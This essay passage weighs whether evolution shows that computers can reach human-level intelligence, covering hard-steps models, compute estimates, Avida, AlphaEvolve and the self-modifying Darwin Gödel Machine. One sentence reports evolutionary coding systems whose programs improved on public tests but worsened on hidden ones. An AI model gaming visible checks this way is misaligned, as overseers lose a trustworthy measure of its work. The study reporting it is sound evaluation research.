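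This makes crows better evidence, because a single lucky circuit in an ancient reptile-like animal can't explain the intelligence of both crows and people. But the study covered only sensory circuits in chickens and mice, not everything that makes a crow clever. Birds and mammals also share many of the same components. Their inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, are much more alike, probably because both groups inherited them from a common ancestor.

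### Hard steps and the age of the Earth

The timing of evolution is also evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that people appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, while the Sun should shine steadily for about 10 billion years in total. He saw no reason why intelligence should take about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it usually evolved much faster, we would expect to be on a younger planet. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that Earth is a rare exception.

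Carter suggested that evolution has to pass a few hard steps to produce intelligence. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he counts a step as hard if it is unlikely to happen in the time available. Many planets would never complete even one of these steps.

The economist Robin Hanson illustrates what this implies with locks. Suppose a thief has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. On average they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so she will almost always fail. In the rare cases where she succeeds, the two easy locks open quickly and the other three each take roughly a quarter of an hour. A lock that took a million years on average would also take roughly a quarter of an hour in those cases, because we are considering only the attempts in which every lock opened in time.

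Hard steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly through a successful planet's history, like darts that land at random along a line. If there are *n* hard steps and a planet is habitable for a time *t*, the average time of step number *m* is:

*m* · *t* ÷ (*n* + 1)

More recent estimates suggest that Earth will be habitable for only about another billion years, so people appeared about 80 per cent of the way through the habitable period. If their appearance was the last hard step, the formula gives *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) = 0.8, and the best estimate is four hard steps.

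The chance that a successful planet would complete all *n* steps this early is 0.8 to the power of *n*. For seven steps it is about 21 per cent, but for a hundred about 1 in 5 billion. So if this model is roughly right, evolution can't have depended on a long series of unlikely accidents. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

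However, the timing limits only the number of hard steps. One step could have odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and leave the same record. The timing also doesn't rule out that most planets get stuck early. Suppose most planets quickly evolve a kind of nervous system that can never support human-level intelligence, and the animals that have it prevent any better kind from evolving. On the few planets where a better kind evolved first, everything would still happen on the usual schedule.

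It also matters which steps were hard. If they were the origins of complex cells and of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, intelligent life could be extremely rare without intelligence being difficult to engineer. Engineers already have electricity and computers, so they don't need to recreate either step. A hard step in the evolution of nervous systems, or between apes and humans, would be much stronger evidence that intelligence is difficult to engineer.

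### The 2025 challenge to hard steps

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and modern humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason to think it was improbable.

An evolutionary step can also seem unique because earlier cases died out without leaving recognisable fossils. For example, the ancestors of plants and algae took in photosynthetic bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. They then found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years earlier, we would probably not know about them. The first species to take a step may also leave no opportunity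 for others to take it, as humans may have done.

Mills and colleagues explain our late arrival by changes in the environment. People need at least half of today's level of oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of Earth's history. Evolution might have produced intelligence fairly promptly once the environment allowed it. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it.

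Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends the model but accepts that the environment caused long delays. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved hundreds of millions of years before oxygen built up in the atmosphere, and no later step that needed oxygen could happen in the meantime. If the delays add up to *D*, the average time of the last step becomes:

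(*n* · *t* + *D*) ÷ (*n* + 1)

Watson takes *t* to be about 5.7 billion years and *D* to be 1.5 billion. People would then appear after an average of 4.3 billion years if there were two hard steps, or 4.65 billion if there were three. They actually appeared after about 4.6 billion, so he estimates two or three hard steps instead of four. He suggests that the steps were photosynthesis, complex cells, and the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals. He includes the human traits because he sees no basic reason why a species with technology couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years.

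Oxygen explains little of that last delay, since there was already enough for people to breathe about 400 million years ago. But the delay doesn't require a hard step either, because large brains may take that long to evolve through a series of fairly likely changes.

Astronomers could test the two views by looking at the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If there are no hard steps, most planets where life begins and lasts long enough should develop oxygen. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, astronomers should almost never find a planet where life has produced oxygen. Watson warns that oxygen can also form without life, so astronomers should look for gases such as methane as well. We would learn more from this test about the early steps than about the evolution of brains.

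### The missing premise about computers

Even if all this evidence showed that intelligence evolves easily, it would be evidence about living tissue. Chalmers's second premise is that if evolution can produce intelligence, engineers can too, but this leaves open what material they would need. If they had to grow neurons in a laboratory, the result would still be an artificial intelligence, but it would not run on a digital computer.

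To reach a conclusion about computers, the evolutionary argument needs a further premise, either substrate independence or at least the claim that silicon is among the materials that can produce intelligence. A similar argument about digestion shows why. Evolution produced digestion, so engineers can probably produce it too. They can do so with a tank of acid and enzymes, but no computer program can digest a meal.

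Shulman and Bostrom describe engineers and evolution as searching for an algorithm that produces human-level intelligence on practical hardware, which assumes that one exists. They do mention that successful models of single neurons might still have small but important faults. Chalmers could use his emulation argument to support the assumption that such an algorithm exists, but some of that argument's premises are disputed.

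Moravec's comparison with flight gives some support to the idea that machines in general could be intelligent. Aeroplanes do with aluminium what birds do with bone and feathers, so at least one ability that evolved in living tissue also works in other materials. But an aeroplane has to push against real air, which a computer simulation of flight does not do. The comparison therefore supports the idea of intelligent computers only if intelligence is more like calculation than like flight.

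Crows make tools and solve new problems without a neocortex, so neither ability requires one. The octopus has a nervous system even more different from ours, and its lineage separated from ours long before either had a large brain. This suggests that engineers don't need to copy the layout of the human brain to get flexible behaviour.

But all of these brains are made of neurons, so comparing them can't show which features of neurons are unnecessary for intelligence. If every car in a country had a petrol engine, comparing the cars might show that the number of cylinders doesn't matter much, but it wouldn't show whether a car could run on a battery.

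A computer could match human performance if the missing premise is true of at least one program, and existing AI systems already provide direct evidence of this for many tasks. To share the human mechanism, a computer would also have to reproduce the relevant workings of neurons, and animals can't provide evidence about whether it could.

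## Experiments with evolution inside computers

If an evolutionary algorithm produced human-level intelligence on a silicon chip, it would show that computers can have such intelligence, which evidence from animals can't. Nobody has done this. Repeating what evolution did would take an enormous amount of computing, so researchers have run much smaller experiments.

### The cost of repeating evolution

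Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to replay the evolution of nervous systems in one year. They counted neurons instead of animals, because scoring the candidates usually takes the most computation in an evolutionary algorithm, and scoring a brain means running it.

About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, a number Shulman and Bostrom rounded to 10⁵, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Humans barely affect the total, since their population was below ten million before farming. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so a computer that simulated their evolution in a year would have to run up to 10⁹ times faster than real time.

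A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOPS is the number of such operations per second. FLOPS therefore measures the speed of a machine, and FLOP the size of a job. The speed needed is:

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × FLOPS per neuron = 10³⁴ × FLOPS per neuron

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed (FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
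| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Neuron with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Neuron divided into many separate parts | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a thousand times too small. They compared the range with a supercomputer that ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and noted that ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply the supercomputer's speed by about 10¹⁵, bringing it to almost exactly 10³¹ FLOPS. Their claim that a century of progress would not be enough is therefore only just true with the lower figure they give, but would be clearly true if that figure were corrected.

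In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. According to Epoch AI, her "evolution anchor" is all the computation performed during evolution since the first neurons. Her median figure was about 10⁴¹ FLOP. This is a total, while Shulman and Bostrom's figures are speeds, which can be converted to totals by multiplying them by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10⁷. Their lowest speed, 10³⁴ FLOPS, gives 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP over a year, which is close to Cotra's figure.

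By comparison, Meta reported using about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and outside estimates for the largest models of 2025 were around 5 × 10²⁶. Most leading companies don't publish how much computation they use, and later runs may be larger. Cotra's estimate is about 200 trillion times the 2025 figure, so even a training run a thousand times bigger would be about 200 billion times too small.

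### What an engineer could save

Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. For example, immune systems and parasites have evolved against each other for hundreds of millions of years, and selection repeatedly removes the same lethal mutations as they reappear. Intelligence also has drawbacks, such as a brain that needs more energy and a longer childhood, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. An engineer could select for problem-solving alone, and could test each candidate on a series of gradually harder problems instead of simulating its whole life.

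Shulman and Bostrom think these savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Starting from the 10³⁷ FLOPS needed for very simple neurons, a saving of 5 orders leaves 10³² FLOPS, which is about 100 trillion of today's fastest supercomputers. A saving of 10 orders leaves 10²⁷ FLOPS, or about a billion of those supercomputers. A saving of 25 orders leaves 10¹² FLOPS, which an ordinary laptop can reach.

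The range is so wide because nobody knows how much of natural selection contributed to intelligence, or how easily a better-designed search could find it. The only successful example is evolution on Earth, and we can't rerun it without the parts that intelligence didn't need. Its success may also have depended on luck, in which case a single rerun would probably fail.

The estimates also leave out some of the computation needed. As Ahuja and Schmidt describe it, Cotra's figure covers the computation done by animals. A simulation would also have to calculate the ground, the weather and the food, which nature provided. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely imitate nature, and point out that one accurate down to the smallest particles would be completely infeasible. A literal replay of evolution is out of reach, but these figures don't show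 whether a much shorter version would work.

### Avida

Much smaller experiments can show how complex abilities evolve. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used a program called Avida, in which the organisms are short computer programs that copy their own instructions. The copying is imperfect, so offspring sometimes have changed, missing or extra instructions. Each population lived on a grid with room for 3,600 organisms, and each new organism replaced an existing one.

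Organisms needed energy to run their instructions, and those with more energy copied themselves faster. They could get extra energy by performing any of nine logical functions on strings of 0s and 1s. The hardest was EQU, which outputs 1 wherever two strings agree. For example, it turns 1100 and 1010 into 1001. The only logical operation among the 26 available instructions was "nand", which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. EQU needs at least five nands, along with other instructions that move the strings to the right places. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

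The first organism could copy itself but couldn't perform any of the functions. The researchers let populations evolve for about 16,000 of its generations, with different functions earning energy:

| Functions that earned extra energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

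EQU evolved only when simpler functions also gave programs energy. No single simpler function was essential, since EQU still evolved in some populations whichever one or two the researchers stopped rewarding. Populations that could get energy only from EQU never evolved it, even though they tried a larger number of distinct programs on average, about 21 million each. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the original length, so a search without useful intermediate steps had almost no chance of finding EQU.

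Lenski and colleagues could also trace every ancestor of a successful organism. In one population, EQU first appeared after 111 steps in which an offspring differed from its parent. It depended on 35 of the organism's 60 instructions, and 22 of those 35 were also needed for simpler functions. The step just before EQU was a harmful mutation that stopped the organism from performing NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. An algorithm that always discarded the worse candidate would have eliminated this line of descent.

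The researchers did not choose which organisms would reproduce, but they wrote the first organism, the instruction set and the list of rewards. They answer the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by pointing out that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. This is a good defence of the theory, but the experiment doesn't show that a similar series of steps leads from simple programs to human intelligence. Also, an organism that performs all nine functions can only evolve to be more efficient.

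### AlphaEvolve

Most random changes to a computer program are useless or break it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve therefore uses language models to suggest the changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the process:

1. A user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and a second program that scores solutions.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database, along with some others for inspiration.
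3. A language model reads them and their scores, and proposes changes to the code.
4. The scoring program runs the new version.
5. Promising versions go into the database, and the process repeats.

One task was to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work takes 49. AlphaEvolve produced a search program that found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48. Google DeepMind (2025) says that the search program developed from a minimal skeleton through 15 mutations. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75 per cent of the time and improved on it about 20 per cent of the time. It also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres.

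These results are new, and no person wrote the winning programs. But the search starts with human knowledge, because a language model trained on a great deal of human code and mathematics proposes changes that a good programmer might try. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of suggestions, whereas its predecessor FunSearch, which used smaller models, needed millions. AlphaEvolve also did better with better language models. Both facts suggest that much of the progress comes from what the models learned in training.

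People also decide what counts as success. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later study of AlphaEvolve, calls the scoring program AlphaEvolve's fitness function and says the user typically provides it. Choosing a good one can be hard. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve also can't work on problems that nobody can write an automatic test for.

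### What the coding systems evolve

Other groups have built similar systems. One, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems to find out where the improvements came from.

The most common change was adjusting numbers in the program. Changes to its overall design were rarer but more likely to raise the score. To see how much adjusting numbers could achieve alone, the researchers took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems, kept their structure fixed, and used a standard tuning method to try 24 sets of numbers. For 13 of 15 programs, this equalled or beat the best score of the whole evolutionary run. In one case, the run had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an intermediate program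 reached 0.886.

About 30 per cent of the lines of code that the systems added were also identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Typically a run improved suddenly and then stopped improving. In programming contests, some of the gains were not real improvements. Two of the four systems produced programs that did better on the public tests but worse on hidden ones for at least 30 per cent of the problems scored.

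Each run lasted only 100 rounds, so longer runs or better systems might do more. The results show that a rising score is weak evidence that a system keeps inventing new methods. They don't mean that AlphaEvolve's mathematical discoveries are wrong, since a program can check that a construction is valid however it was found.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that solve other problems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar process to the program that makes the changes. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change and measures the result.

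The experiment began with one coding agent, a language model with two simple tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, an agent examined records of its own attempts at programming problems, proposed a new feature, and added it to its own code. If the new agent could still edit code, it went into an archive. Agents with higher scores or fewer offspring were more likely to be chosen as parents, but any agent in the archive could be chosen.

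The first agent solved 20 per cent of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent. A separate run on Polyglot, another set of programming problems, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Some of the changes that led to the best agent lowered the score, much like the harmful mutation in Avida.

The researchers also tested two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in later agents could not help them make further changes. The other kept no archive and built each agent from the latest working one. Both did worse than the full system. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also beat the first agent on Polyglot, which was not used during its evolution, so its improvements were not limited to one test.

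The software around the language model improved, but the model itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. The agents learned to view and replace particular lines instead of whole files, to make several attempts at a problem, and to have a model choose the best one. People supplied the language model, the tests, the first agent and the rules for choosing parents, which the agents could not edit. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at programming tests is also better at improving itself. This seems reasonable for a coding agent, but would not hold for one evolved to diagnose rashes.

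An agent that scores well may not produce good descendants. A successor system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore selects where to continue by evaluating whole branches of the family tree instead of single agents, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). People still guide this search by choosing the test.

### Why artificial evolution runs out of novelty

Life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years, but evolutionary algorithms usually stop producing improvements after a while, even when the computer keeps running.

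This happens for several reasons. Once a robot walks as well as its body allows, a score for walking can't reward anything else. A search can also get stuck at a design that every small change makes worse. The environment usually stays the same, whereas in nature each new species changes the conditions for others. Trees, for example, made it possible to live by climbing. The engineer's way of describing candidates can also rule out most novelty. For example, evolution can't produce a wing if each candidate is a list of numbers that controls four legs.

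The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley argues that goals can be an obstacle. In 2011 he and Joel Lehman evolved controllers for a simulated robot in two mazes. When they scored each robot by how close it finished to the exit, most robots ended up in dead ends near the exit, because leaving a dead end meant moving away from it. Only 3 of 40 runs solved the harder maze. When the researchers instead rewarded robots for finishing where earlier robots had not, 39 of 40 runs solved it.

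Rewarding novelty works well in a maze because a maze has a limited number of places to finish. In a larger space, a search could keep producing useless differences, such as robots that fall over in new ways. Edward Hughes and colleagues, whose definition of open-endedness Zhang and colleagues cite, therefore require a system to keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. Random noise on a screen is always new, but it doesn't qualify because there is nothing to learn from it. A ticking clock doesn't qualify either, because it soon stops being new.

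Researchers have tried to meet both requirements in several ways:

- Some algorithms keep the best example of each different kind of solution instead of only the best overall. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine is a looser version of this idea.
- In 2019 Stanley, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Rui Wang evolved obstacle courses together with simulated robots that had to cross them. The program kept courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and let robots move from one course to another. Some robots learned to cross courses that robots trained on those courses alone could not.
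- More recent systems ask a language model which new results are interesting. This filters out noise, but the model's idea of what is interesting comes largely from human writing.

Clune hopes that algorithms that invent their own problems as well as solve them could eventually produce general intelligence. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper, which he co-wrote, notes that its system is still limited to a single objective and suggests evolving the tasks as well. None of these systems has yet come close to the variety that natural evolution produced, but they have also had far less time and computing power.

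### Whether training a language model is like evolution

People sometimes say that AI systems "evolve", and training a language model does resemble evolution in one way. Many small changes add up to abilities that nobody designed. In other ways the two processes are very different:

| | Natural selection | Training a language model on text |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Random changes across a population | Usually one network, with a calculated change to every weight |
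| Selection | Some organisms leave more offspring than others | No rivals; each step aims to reduce the error |
| Inheritance | Offspring receive genes from their parents | The same network continues with its new weights |
| Environment | A physical world full of other evolving organisms | A collection of text, mostly written by people |
| Goal | None | Predict the next token |

The biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection are variation, unequal reproduction and inheritance. Training a single network meets none of them, because there is no population. Training with rewards is a little closer to natural selection, since the model produces several answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. But the answers don't reproduce, and the program still calculates how to change the weights.

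Evolution also affects brains less directly than training affects a network. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Genes can't specify each connection, so they guide the growth of a brain that then learns. Training sets every weight in a language model, so it is more like evolution and childhood learning combined than like either alone.

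The AI industry is a better candidate for evolution. Companies release different models, drop the failures and build on the successes. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that this may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that processes can be more or less Darwinian. AI companies copy ideas from their rivals as well as from their own earlier models, and engineers make large changes because they expect them to work. Boudry and Friederich compare this to the domestication of animals, in which people select the traits they want. Their paper is about whether AI systems will evolve to be selfish, but the same differences mean that an industry directed by intelligent engineers can't show what undirected selection would achieve.

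The text used for training matters even more. Human brains evolved without any books to learn from, while a language model learns from explanations, arguments, stories and computer programs written by people whose brains had already evolved. If such a model matched people at every mental task, it would show that a computer can perform at a human level, but not that evolution inside a computer could have produced that performance without us. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine have the same limitation, because their mutations come from language models. Avida is a much better test of blind evolution, but it produced only simple logic.

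### Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's objection

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that computers can't achieve AGI and that truly open-ended evolution can't happen inside them. If they are right, more computing power would never be enough for either.

Their argument is about affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that things present to someone with a particular goal. To a builder, a brick is part of a wall. To a camper on a windy night, it is something to hold down a tent. It could also prop a door open, crush garlic or, if heated and wrapped in a towel, warm a bed. In outline, the argument is:

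1. General intelligence requires finding and using new affordances.
2. Nobody can list in advance all the uses an object might have.
3. An algorithm can deal only with what someone has defined in advance.
4. So no algorithm can find and use new affordances as organisms do.
5. So no system equivalent to a Turing machine can have general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues apply this to robots as well as to programs without bodies. Their definition of general intelligence includes choosing one's own goals, using common sense and coping with ambiguity. One of their examples is a puzzle in which each row of digits has a number next to it. The puzzle is very hard to solve with algebra, but the number is the count of closed loops in the row's digits. For example, 8096 gives 5, because the 8 has two loops and the other digits have one each. Solving the puzzle requires seeing the digits as shapes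 instead of quantities.

They also think that organisms have goals of their own because they constantly build and repair themselves. A bacterium has to find food to survive, so sugar matters to it. Nothing matters to an ordinary program in this way. Jaeger (2023) developed this part of the argument after language models had become popular, and he still defends the distinction. The notes to a 2026 podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, describe the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a basic difference between living organisms and AI.

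Step 2 is plausible, but step 3 is weak because a program doesn't need a list of answers to produce new ones. Nobody could list every English sentence that people will need, but a small grammar and a dictionary can generate sentences that no one has written before. Similarly, a robot that needs to hold down a tent could look for anything heavy enough that won't roll away. It could choose a brick even if nobody had told it that bricks can hold down tents.

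Roli and colleagues could reply that someone still had to tell the robot about weight and rolling, and that a new use might depend on a property the robot doesn't represent. For example, a soft brick can be used to draw because it leaves a red mark on pavement. But a robot that learns from a camera doesn't need its makers to name every property. The camera limits what the robot can detect, but human eyes have limits too, and people learned to draw with chalk without needing a new sense.

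Avida gives another reason to doubt step 3. Its organisms repeatedly reused instructions from simple functions to build a harder one, in ways the researchers had not planned. Roli and colleagues could fairly answer that the researchers had listed all nine rewarded functions beforehand, so nothing in Avida discovered a new kind of goal.

Roli and colleagues' conclusion also conflicts with the argument that a computer could simulate a person, since a simulated camper could find new uses for simulated bricks. They must therefore hold that something organisms do can't be simulated well enough. They point to the way living things maintain themselves, but a process can sustain itself and still follow laws that a computer can calculate. For example, the heat of a simulated flame can keep its simulated fuel burning.

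The point about goals is stronger, though it mostly concerns mechanism. A machine that never wants anything for its own sake, as a hungry animal wants food, might still be excellent at finding out which problems matter to its users. For some work, such as deciding what a laboratory should study next, choosing the problem is a large part of the task. If machines could not learn to do that, they would fail the human-task standard. Whether they can is a question for experiments, because the fact that uses can't be listed doesn't settle it.

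### How to test the objection

A fair test would use objects made for it, so that neither people nor machines could have read about them. Engineers could put a robot and a person in a workshop full of these objects and give each a practical problem, such as a leaking pipe, without the usual tools. To allow for the robot's clumsiness, the person could work through the same robot body by remote control. Judges would score the solutions without knowing whether the person or the robot had produced them.

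If robots improvised as well as people across many such tests, step 4 would be false as a claim about performance. Supporters could still say that each solution was implicit in the robot's program, but one could equally say that every human invention was implicit in the inventor's brain. Unless supporters said beforehand what would count as a new use, no result could count against their claim.

A single failure would be weak evidence for the objection, because the robot might only need better training. The evidence would be stronger if machines kept improving at familiar tasks for many years but made no progress with unfamiliar objects, regardless of their design or computing power. It would be stronger still if someone identified a process in living things that affects how they solve problems and proved that no computer could approximate it.

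Testing the claim about evolution requires a different experiment. Researchers could start a digital world with simple self-copying programs and no list of rewarded functions, and let it run for as long as possible. If the organisms kept developing new abilities, and those abilities kept creating opportunities for others, it would be hard to argue that attempts at open-ended evolution in computers are "doomed to fail". If the world stopped changing, that would support Roli and colleagues' claim only slightly, because each of the Avida populations had a few thousand organisms and about 16,000 generations, and a population of real bacteria that small would not have produced a brain in that many generations either.
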